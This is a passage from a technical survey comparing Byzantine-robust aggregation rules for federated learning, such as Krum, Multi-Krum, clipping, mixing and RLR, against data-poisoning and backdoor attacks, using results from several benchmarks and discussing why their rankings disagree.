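The lower bound gives a standard for comparing rules. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced the robustness coefficient κ, used earlier for ARC and Multi-Krum. A rule's κ limits the ratio of its squared error to the honest clients' average squared deviation. After enough training with such a rule, the squared length of ḡ is at most about 4κG², so a smaller κ gives a better guarantee for the final model.

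The ten hospitals also show how small κ can be. If the two hospitals at 1 are attackers, the honest ones agree perfectly and the rule has to return 0. If they are specialists, returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0625 with a heterogeneity of 0.1875, a ratio of one third. The same calculation for any n and f gives a minimum of f/(n − 2f). The proved limit for Krum is 6(n − f)/(n − 2f). For 100 clients, the formulas give:

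| Assumed attackers f | Best possible κ | Krum | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 6.1 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 6.8 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 14.4 |

The last three columns are upper limits, so the true values may be lower. But Krum's coefficient stays near 1 even with a single attacker, nearly 100 times the best possible value.

*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for centred clipping. These figures require a clipping threshold that depends on the honest spread, which the server would have to estimate. The paper also shows that distant attackers bias the result even when clipping starts from the true mean. If the attackers all push in one direction and their share is moderate, the squared error is the honest spread multiplied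 by f/(n − 2f), which is the best possible κ.

Wang and colleagues treat this bias as a flaw and discard updates beyond the threshold instead of clipping them. This removes all influence from distant attackers, but also from honest clients beyond the threshold. It still cannot beat the lower bound against attackers who stay within the spread of honest updates.

### Bucketing: averaging random groups first

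A server can also make the updates more alike before it applies a robust rule. In the bucketing method of Karimireddy and colleagues, the server shuffles the updates in each round, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and applies Krum or another robust rule to the averages. The average of s independently drawn updates has 1/s the variance of a single update, and the shuffling prevents the rule from ignoring the same client in every round.

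Suppose ten honest clients send +1 and ten send -1. Krum returns +1 or -1, although the mean is 0. If the server first pairs the clients at random and averages each pair, about half of the averages are 0. Krum with f = 0 then returns exactly 0 unless every pair contains two equal updates, which happens in about one round in 730.

However, one attacker can corrupt its whole group's average. If five of the 20 clients are malicious and land in different pairs, they corrupt five of the ten averages. Pairing (s = 2) can therefore halve the share of attackers a rule tolerates in the worst case, from nearly 50% to about 25%. For Krum, Karimireddy and colleagues' proof allows up to a quarter of the averages to be corrupt, so pairing lowers the limit to one client in eight.

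They tested pairing on the two digit experiments in which Krum had done badly, one without attackers and one with the mimic attack.

| Rule | No attackers, alone → with pairing | Mimic attack, alone → with pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.9% → 93.3% | 37.3% → 53.2% |
| Median of each parameter | 80.4% → 95.6% | 64.3% → 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% → 97.3% | 78.9% → 91.2% |
| Plain averaging | 98.8% → 98.7% | 92.7% → 92.7% |

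Pairing removed most of the accuracy loss that the two medians caused when there was no attack, but only about a third of Krum's. Under the mimic attack, no rule in the table did better than plain averaging. The attackers send only copies of an honest update, so defending against them helps little, and favouring the client they copy can greatly reduce accuracy.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Nearest-neighbour mixing, proposed in *Fixing by Mixing*, groups updates by distance instead of at random. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. It then applies Krum or another robust rule to the n averages.

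In the seven-client example with f = 1, each average covers six updates and leaves out the most distant one. For every honest client, the most distant update is the attacker's 10, so all six honest updates become their mean, 0.33. The attacker's average leaves out -1.2, so its update becomes 2.2. Krum then returns 0.33, compared with 0.9 without mixing.

If the attacker sends 2.9, mixing helps much less. The four majority clients are further from -1.2 than from 2.9, so their averages include the attacker's value and leave out an honest client's. Five of the seven averages are 1.02, and Krum returns that value, only slightly better than the 1.2 it returned without mixing.

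Adding mixing to a rule with coefficient κ gives a new coefficient of at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1). For Krum with 100 clients, this reduces the limit on the coefficient from 6.1 to 0.57 with one attacker. With ten attackers, the limit is 6.9, slightly worse than the 6.8 for Krum alone. Wang and colleagues note that mixing improves the guarantee only when the attackers' share is small, and for Krum the formula shows an improvement only up to a share just below 10%. Mixing keeps the breakdown point at one half when B = 0, and it does not depend on a random shuffle. Finding the neighbours takes time of order dn², about the same as Krum.

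Allouah and colleagues compared bucketing and mixing on handwritten digits. They used 17 clients, four of them malicious, with a Dirichlet concentration of α = 0.1. The table shows the same worst-case score over five untargeted attacks as in the ARC experiments:

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
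| Median of each parameter | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing made each rule much more reliable, but still left it 19 to 28 points below the 98.0% that averaging reached without attackers. The test was also hard on bucketing, because 24% of clients were malicious and bucketing with groups of two can tolerate at most 25%. Mixing did far better here than its guarantee would suggest, because the guarantee covers worse cases than these five attacks.

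Mixing alone can still fail when the clients differ even more. In the ARC experiments, the trimmed mean and the geometric median already included mixing, but they reached only about 15% accuracy on the most uneven split of the digits, with ten honest clients and one attacker. Adding ARC raised both above 85%, and they stayed there with two attackers. With three attackers, the trimmed mean with ARC still reached about 70%.

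### Who loses accuracy

The lower bound gives the size of the unavoidable error but not how it is divided among clients. Selection rules place most of it on clients with rare data. *Attack of the Tails* tested this with 200 clients, ten of which took part in each round. It gave its photographs of Southwest Airlines planes to ten honest clients as well as to the attacker. Krum never selected an update from any of the ten honest clients with these photographs during training, so it also discarded what they had learned from all their other pictures.

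Multi-Krum accepted these clients only when several of them took part in the same round, because their updates were then close to one another. By chance, two or more of the ten take part together in only about 8% of rounds. An honest client with rare data therefore depends on similar clients being present, and colluding attackers get accepted in the same way.

Norm-difference clipping, the paper's name for norm bounding, excludes no clients, so the airline clients would keep some influence under it, though the paper did not measure how much. In the three-client example, the minority kept its full influence under a loose threshold and lost it as the threshold tightened. Clipping is therefore fairer than selection when the threshold is above the length of most minority updates, but a threshold that high also gives attackers more influence.

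The bias also affects whole classes. Bao and He describe a case in which honest gradients form two clusters, each from clients holding a different class. Krum and similar rules always choose the larger cluster, so the model learns to assign every input to that class. In practice the loss is usually partial. In the test without attackers, *Fed-Credit* measured about 96% accuracy for FedAvg, the median and the trimmed mean, but 85.3% for Krum. Multi-Krum recovered most of that loss by averaging several selected updates, and reached 93.1%.

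Overall accuracy can hide much larger losses for a rare class. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) reports the F1 score for a rare class, which is high only if the model finds most cases of that class and raises few false alarms.

| Method | Accuracy | Minority-class F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 84.1% | 0.72 |
| FedAvg, under attack | 67.7% | 0.03 |
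| Robust aggregation, under attack | 76.7% | 0.39 |
| Robust aggregation with privacy noise, under attack | 65.1% | 0.12 |

Under attack, the model was far more useful for the minority class with robust aggregation than with undefended averaging. Still, compared with the clean run, accuracy fell by about 7 points and F1 by nearly half. The attack and the defence both contributed to this drop, but their shares are unknown because the robust rule was not run without an attacker.

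### Client history and personal models

A server might learn over many rounds which clients to trust. The simplest use of history is momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its recent gradients:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ

With β = 0.9, momentum averages a client's gradients over roughly ten steps. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* proved that honest clients' averages move closer together during training, which limits how far attackers can shift the combined update. But the proof assumes that all clients draw from the same distribution. Averaging over time reduces the noise from random batches, but it doesn't remove the difference between a specialist hospital's gradients and other clients', because that difference is present in every round.

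The comparison of bucketing and mixing confirms this limit. Every client used momentum with β = 0.9, even in the runs without either repair, where Krum still fell to 10.2%. Karimireddy and colleagues also found that momentum alone was not enough against two strong attacks on uneven data, although it helped when combined with bucketing.

The server can also keep a record of each client's behaviour. *Fed-Credit* weights clients by a credibility score, and in the test without attackers it reached about 96% accuracy, the same as FedAvg. Such a record can expose a client that behaves erratically, but it cannot distinguish an honest client with specialised data from an attacker who has imitated one since the first round.

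Personalisation changes the goal by letting each of the ten hospitals use its own model, whereas the lower bound applies to a single shared one. If the server produces w = 0 and the two specialists then adjust their own copies to 1, Krum's error no longer harms them. However, Bao and He point out that Ditto, which trains a personal model for each client alongside a shared one, still needs the shared model to be robust.

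In the aircraft-engine federation of Mitra and colleagues, giving each operator its own output layers protected against the backdoor only when the server also applied Krum to the shared part of the model. Personal layers also need enough local data to train them, so they help a large specialist hospital more than a small clinic with a handful of unusual cases.

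## The four defences tested under the same conditions

The experiments described so far used different data, networks, attacks and numbers of clients, so their attack success rates are not comparable. Dao and colleagues built BackFed to run many attacks and defences in a single set-up. It covers norm bounding (which they call norm clipping), Krum and RLR. They published no results for differential privacy, so figures for the accuracy lost by using it have to come from a separate study.

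### The set-up

Dao and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 images among 100 clients using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5, and ten clients took part in each round. FEMNIST contains handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. Each of 3,550 writers was a client, and 30 took part in each round. Attackers controlled 10% of the clients and poisoned 20 of the 64 images in each of their training batches. They did not know which defence the server used.

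Each run started from a model that FedAvg had trained without attackers. On CIFAR-10 this took 2,000 rounds and gave 74.0% accuracy. The server then switched to the defence and trained for another 300 rounds before the attack began. These extra rounds matter because a defence changes the global model, and therefore the updates that clients send later.

In the repeated attack, malicious clients poisoned their data whenever the server selected them during a window of 300 rounds. The server selected ten of the 100 clients each round, and about a third of the CIFAR-10 rounds contained no attacker, while about a quarter contained two or more. The main measure is the attack success rate averaged over the last 30 rounds of the window. In the single-round attack, the malicious clients enlarged their updates and attacked only once.

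### Repeated attacks and a single large one

The simplest backdoor used a fixed pattern of 5 × 5 pixels. On CIFAR-10 the attack success rates were:

| Rule | Repeated attack, average | Repeated attack, highest round | Single-round attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 70.5% | 99.4% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 20.2% | 75.8% |
| RLR | 11.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Norm clipping stopped the single-round attack completely but barely weakened the repeated attack, because clipping works only against oversized updates and only the single-round attack depends on them. Krum did well against the repeated attack but badly against the single-round attack.

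Krum applies a single client's update each round, so it either excludes the attackers or applies one attacker's update in full. During the repeated attack it must have picked honest clients most of the time, so the small malicious updates had little chance to add up. In the single-round attack, according to Dao and colleagues, the enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, which gave the attackers the best scores.

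This requires a large group of attackers. With ten clients, Krum's condition allows f to be at most 3, and each score then covers five neighbours. An attacker far from every honest client needs five other attackers close by to get a low score, so the round must include at least six. The CIFAR-10 federation had ten malicious clients and ten places per round, so malicious clients may have filled most of the places. If so, the 75.8% comes from a round without an honest majority, where Krum offers no guarantee. On FEMNIST, Krum limited the single-round attack to 0.6%, compared with 87.6% under FedAvg.

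RLR's 0% in the single-round attack is harder to interpret. RLR does not limit the size of a step, so if the vote failed on most parameters, the server took a very large step away from the backdoor. That step could have ruined the model for ordinary images too. A ruined model can also score 0% on a backdoor test, and Dao and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy after this attack.

### The peak behind RLR's average

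Under RLR, the backdoor worked on every test image in at least one round of the repeated attack, although its success rate averaged only 11.3%. The same happened in all five repeated attacks on CIFAR-10. Two of these attacks peaked at 46.1% and 50.5% under FedAvg, so against them RLR's worst rounds were worse than using no defence.

Under RLR, the edge-case attack, which uses rare images as its trigger, had an average success rate of only 2.8% in the last 30 rounds of the attack. After the attackers stopped, its success rate was above 50% for 133 rounds, compared with none under FedAvg. An unstable model would explain these figures better than a well-hidden backdoor. If the model had started to assign nearly every image to the attacker's chosen class, the success rate would be high with or without a trigger. The update steps that RLR reverses could push a model into this state and out again.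 Only the accuracy in those rounds could confirm this, but an operator who releases the model from a single round would have reason to worry in either case.

### Triggers that adapt to the model

The other repeated attacks included A3FL, which keeps adjusting its trigger, and IBA, which trains a second network to produce a trigger for each image. The table shows average success rates over the last 30 attack rounds.

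| Data and attack | FedAvg | Norm clipping | Krum | RLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, edge cases | 46.6% | 46.8% | 32.5% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, A3FL | 96.9% | 90.0% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, IBA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60.8% |
| FEMNIST, fixed pattern | 65.2% | 66.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| FEMNIST, edge cases | 91.6% | 93.8% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| FEMNIST, A3FL | 60.1% | 64.7% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| FEMNIST, IBA | 97.6% | 98.0% | 100% | 73.9% |

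None of the defences stopped IBA, partly because of a weakness that aggregation can't fix. Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers worked on up to 60% of the CIFAR-10 test images even before the attackers began to poison the model, because such triggers exploit mistakes that an unpoisoned model already makes. These triggers would still have worked if the server had excluded every attacker, so protection against them must include making the model itself more robust.

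Krum did slightly worse than FedAvg against edge cases on FEMNIST. Results for a variant of Multi-Krum in the same benchmark suggest why. In this variant, the server knew exactly how many updates were malicious in each round and discarded that many. Against the fixed pattern, 83% of the discarded updates were malicious on CIFAR-10, but only 26% were on FEMNIST. Against edge cases on FEMNIST, 2% were malicious, compared with about 10% if the server had discarded updates at random. The edge-case attackers' updates were closer to the rest than many honest clients' updates were.

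### Accuracy without attackers

Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch under each defence, with no malicious clients, to measure how much the defence alone reduces accuracy. The results are in the FEMNIST section of their appendix, but the table does not name the dataset.

| Rule | Accuracy without attackers | Benign cost |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 74.8% | none |
| Norm clipping | 73.3% | 1.5 points |
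| Krum | 68.2% | 6.6 points |
| RLR | 27.9% | 46.9 points |

The difference between FedAvg and norm clipping may be due to chance. Multi-Krum is equivalent to FedAvg when the number of attackers is set to zero, because it then discards no updates. Yet its accuracy of 72.5% differed from FedAvg's by 2.3 points, which suggests that results can vary by this much between runs. The losses under Krum and RLR are too large to be explained by this variation.

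RLR's 27.9% accuracy may help explain its success against the FEMNIST backdoors, since a model that learns little about letters from honest clients may also learn little from attackers. The attacked models started from FedAvg's trained weights, so they were probably more accurate than this, but the comparison does not include their accuracy under attack.

In the original EMNIST test, by contrast, RLR lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, but the model had to learn ten digits instead of 62 characters. Each FEMNIST writer contributed about 227 images, fewer than four per class, so a round of 30 clients may include few with examples of a rare letter, and RLR tends to reverse what so few clients contribute. The server learning rate may also have lowered accuracy on FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues set it to 0.1 for every defence that uses one, and training a model from scratch takes a long time when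 the steps are small and some are reversed.

FLAME, which combines selection, clipping and noise, discarded 39.3% of honest updates in rounds without attackers and still reached 72.6% accuracy. If the discarded updates usually come from writers with similar handwriting, the model could be much less accurate for those writers than this figure suggests.

All the CIFAR-10 results use α = 0.5. Dao and colleagues list robustness at different levels of heterogeneity among their aims, but they report no results at other values of α. The best evidence on how α affects RLR is still the test by Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu, in which the accuracy lost to RLR rose steeply with skew.

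### The missing result for differential privacy

*A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies* (Makris, Dousis and colleagues, 2026) measured differential privacy without attackers. All ten clients took part in each of 25 rounds. The server added noise after clipping and adjusted the clipping threshold to the lengths of the updates as training went on. On MNIST, FedAvg reached an accuracy of 95.4% with IID data and 95.2% at α = 0.5, compared with 29.5% and 10.2% when differential privacy was added. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy with differential privacy was between 10.0% and 10.7% for both kinds of data, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

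The noise must be the main cause, because accuracy collapsed even when all clients had similar data. Accuracy was then already too low to fall much further, so the experiment cannot show how heterogeneity changes the amount of accuracy lost to differential privacy. With 20 clients and 50 rounds, MNIST accuracy under differential privacy was still far below that of the other methods.

These results apply to small federations. With the same z and M, the noise in the average would be 650 times smaller in a round of 6,500 phones. The results also come from a different task and training schedule than those in BackFed, so they cannot be used to rank differential privacy against Krum or RLR.

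### Krum and Multi-Krum on uneven data

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FLPoison, a broader benchmark with 15 attacks and 17 defences. All clients take part in every round, and each test uses either IID data or a Dirichlet split with α = 0.5. The benchmark does not include RLR, but it includes CRFL, a defence similar to weak differential privacy that clips the weights of the whole model and adds noise to them. The table shows averages over seven data-poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10, six of them backdoors, with clients making several passes over their data in each round.

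| Rule | Clean accuracy under attack, IID → uneven | Attack success rate, IID → uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 66.5% → 69.5% | 41.6% → 55.8% |
| Norm clipping | 67.4% → 70.1% | 53.2% → 58.3% |
| Clipping plus noise (CRFL) | 51.1% → 61.7% | 59.6% → 58.7% |
| Krum | 75.0% → 55.2% | 7.9% → 10.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 74.4% → 71.9% | 8.3% → 8.2% |

Krum and Multi-Krum blocked backdoors equally well and, with IID data, were equally accurate. With uneven data, Krum lost almost 20 points of accuracy and Multi-Krum only 2.5. Both rules score updates by the same distances, so most of the difference must come from how many updates the server averages afterwards. Zhang and colleagues recommend both rules against data poisoning, but these figures support only Multi-Krum when clients hold different data.

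Norm clipping was almost as accurate as plain averaging but did not protect against these backdoors. Clipping with noise was less accurate and protected no better. All the figures come from runs under attack, so they don't show how much accuracy each defence loses when there is no attack. Averages over seven attacks can also hide a few total failures. Plain averaging was more accurate on uneven data than on IID data, which makes sense only if at least one attack badly damaged the model in the IID runs.

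### Multi-Krum without a central server

Some federations have no server, and clients send their models directly to one another. In *BackDFL*, Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026) tested defences in this setting with 20 clients, 15% of them malicious. Each client exchanged models with ten neighbours, applied the defence to the models it received and averaged the result with its own. The table gives the highest attack success rate among honest clients, first with IID data and then at α = 0.5. Neurotoxin is a backdoor attack that mainly changes parameters honest clients rarely update.

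| Data and attack | Multi-Krum | Norm clipping | Weak differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin | 12.8% → 20.5% | 24.5% → 25.8% | 25.4% → 26.9% |
| CIFAR-10, A3FL | 37.0% → 77.6% | 23.5% → 38.8% | 22.4% → 40.8% |
| CIFAR-10, IBA | 77.5% → 79.3% | 78.5% → 84.0% | 80.0% → 87.0% |
| Traffic signs, Neurotoxin | 6.0% → 77.3% | 35.7% → 29.1% | 56.6% → 53.1% |
| Traffic signs, A3FL | 4.9% → 85.1% | 58.2% → 52.7% | 65.0% → 60.5% |
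| Traffic signs, IBA | 4.6% → 84.1% | 80.6% → 74.6% | 84.4% → 80.4% |

On IID traffic signs, Multi-Krum stopped all three attacks. On uneven traffic signs, each attack succeeded at least 77% of the time, more often than under norm clipping. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, Multi-Krum did somewhat better than norm clipping against Neurotoxin and IBA but much worse against A3FL. Bouchiha and colleagues say Multi-Krum is weak on uneven data because it relies on honest updates being similar. A client that compares only ten neighbours can't easily tell which models are malicious when those neighbours hold different data. Once it accepts a malicious model, its own model changes too, and it passes the backdoor on.

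Uneven data also lowered accuracy more under Multi-Krum than under norm clipping. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the worst-served honest client fell by 10 to 12 points under Multi-Krum and by 6 to 7 points under norm clipping. Part of each drop comes from the uneven data itself. All these runs were under attack, so the extra loss under Multi-Krum may come both from discarding honest updates and from the attack.

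When Bouchiha and colleagues ran Neurotoxin on smartphone movement data with a central server, Multi-Krum was among the best defences, with attack success rates of roughly 16% to 21%. Norm clipping and weak differential privacy left the model much more vulnerable. The results without a server therefore show how Multi-Krum can perform when clients see few updates and hold dissimilar data, but they do not predict its performance in an ordinary federation with a server.

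### A rule designed to cost nothing

*FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) argues that a server should depart from FedAvg only when an update is clearly abnormal. Its rule takes the median of each parameter, measures each update's squared distance from those medians, and reduces an update's weight only if that distance is unusually large. If no update exceeds the limit, the server takes exactly the same step as FedAvg.

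He tested FedTether with ten clients at α = 0.3. With three malicious clients, CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack was:

| Rule | Small hidden shifts | Sign reversal | Large random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
| FedTether, fixed version | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

The hidden shifts stay within the spread of the honest updates. FedAvg tolerated them, but Multi-Krum's accuracy was nearly 30 points lower than FedAvg's, probably because Multi-Krum discarded honest clients and kept attackers. With four malicious clients, its accuracy fell to 14.8%. Random noise is easy to recognise, and Multi-Krum kept the model useful under that attack, whereas the model was useless without it.

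Al-Masri also reports that FedTether loses no accuracy without attackers, but he gives no figure. The comparison cannot show how much accuracy Multi-Krum would lose in deployment, because he gave it the true number of attackers. When that number is zero, the server does not need to discard any updates.

Whether FedTether lowers accuracy depends on how similar the honest clients are. Its limit can be as low as 2.5 times the median squared distance, so an honest client may lose weight once its distance from the centre is about 1.6 times the typical distance. In the running example without the attacker, the median of the six honest updates is 0.95. The clients that send -1.0 and -1.2 score above 60, far over the limit of 3, and their weights fall to almost zero. FedTether then moves the model by 1.05 instead of 0.33, as would a rule that keeps only the majority. Honest distances probably vary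 less in large networks, so losses this severe may be rare, but the design does not prevent them.

### Language models

None of these comparisons ranks the defences on language models. Dao and colleagues attacked two language models, but neither had a defence. One was a small model that predicts the next word in Reddit comments, and the other was ALBERT, a compact transformer that clients fine-tuned to classify tweets as positive or negative. The attackers enlarged their updates, and the backdoors worked more than 95% of the time, both during the 200-round attack and for 200 rounds afterwards.

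Norm clipping would be the obvious defence to try, since the attackers relied on enlarged updates. But its results on images may not carry over to text, because Yoo and Kwak showed that attackers can hide text backdoors in words that honest clients never use. It is still an open question how the four defences compare when many clients fine-tune a large language model together.

### Why the rankings disagree

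Two careful benchmarks reached very different results for FLAME. Zhang and colleagues rank it among the best defences, and in their CIFAR-10 tests it held the backdoor success rate to about 20% on average. In the tests by Dao and colleagues, the fixed-pattern backdoor succeeded 84.2% of the time with FLAME and 58.2% with no defence. Only 4.1% of the updates that FLAME discarded in that test were malicious, so it mostly removed honest clients' updates and gave the attackers more weight.

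In FLPoison, every client takes part in each round, whereas BackFed draws a new sample of clients each time. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) also used full participation in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, because a random sample can contain more attackers than honest clients, which violates the assumptions behind the rules they tested. Even with full participation, they found that some rules fail on uneven data when there are no attackers.

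A rule that works with a fixed group of clients can fail when the server samples different clients each round. Al-Masri tested 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, with the server drawing 20 per round. About 6% of such rounds contain nine or more attackers, too many for Krum's condition. Multi-Krum averaged 22.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of nearly 14 points across runs, while undefended averaging reached 61.2% under the same hidden shifts. Rounds that break the condition cannot fully explain this result, since Multi-Krum also did badly against this attack when all ten clients took part. But a rule is likely to give less stable results when the number of attackers and the mix of data change each round.

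The share of attackers matters even when it is constant. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share from 10% to 48% on MNIST, Krum's average accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 35%. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, Krum's condition n > 2f + 2 no longer holds. A benchmark that includes such a test will rank Krum lower than one that stops at 10%, and which benchmark is relevant depends on the federation.

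The amount of local training can also reverse a ranking. In FLPoison's untargeted attacks on uneven CIFAR-10 data, norm clipping averaged 63.5% accuracy and Multi-Krum 46.0% when clients sent the gradient from a single step. When clients trained for several passes, Multi-Krum averaged 71.5% and norm clipping 67.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer local training makes large malicious deviations stand out more. Experiments with single gradients, which much of the theory assumes, may therefore be a poor guide to federations that use FedAvg.

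The server's settings affect both the attack and the accuracy without attackers. Dao and colleagues found that a high server learning rate makes a backdoor take hold quickly but also fade sooner once the attack stops. They tested the defences at 0.1, where backdoors grow more slowly and last longer, but recommend 0.4 to 0.6. The effect of server momentum is also hard to predict. It greatly improved accuracy on very uneven data in the experiments by Hsu and colleagues, but when Makris and colleagues added it on MNIST at α = 0.5, accuracy without attackers was 76.7%, compared with 95.2% for FedAvg.

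The clients' batch size can determine whether a defence appears to work, so testing only the default setting can be misleading. Bouchiha and colleagues' defence, ABALANCE, accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the client's own, and adapts that limit during training. They reported that on uneven traffic-sign data, the A3FL backdoor had a success rate of 7.4% under ABALANCE with their default batch size of 32. With a batch size of 16, the rate rose to 57.6%, close to the 61.2% measured without a defence.

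Tuning is a particular problem when researchers compare their own method with older ones, because they know which settings suit their own. Al-Masri kept FedTether's settings the same in every test and gave Multi-Krum information that no real server has, which makes his comparison fairer than many. But his attackers did not adapt to FedTether or work together, and he leaves such attacks to future work. Coordinated attackers could try to shift the median that FedTether uses to measure every distance.

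Independent benchmarks have a different weakness, because the researchers who run them have to reimplement and tune many methods they did not design. Dao and colleagues tried to follow each method's original settings, and they warn that their code may contain errors. They also found errors in earlier work. For example, A3FL's official code allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and correcting this made the attack considerably weaker.

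Small differences between rules may also come from chance. In the aircraft-engine tests by Mitra and colleagues, Krum held the backdoor to 6.4% on average over five runs, and to exactly 0% in two of them. Against untargeted attacks, Krum's results varied much more from run to run than those of the trimmed mean and the median. A benchmark that runs each combination once could therefore rank Krum above or below these rules by luck.
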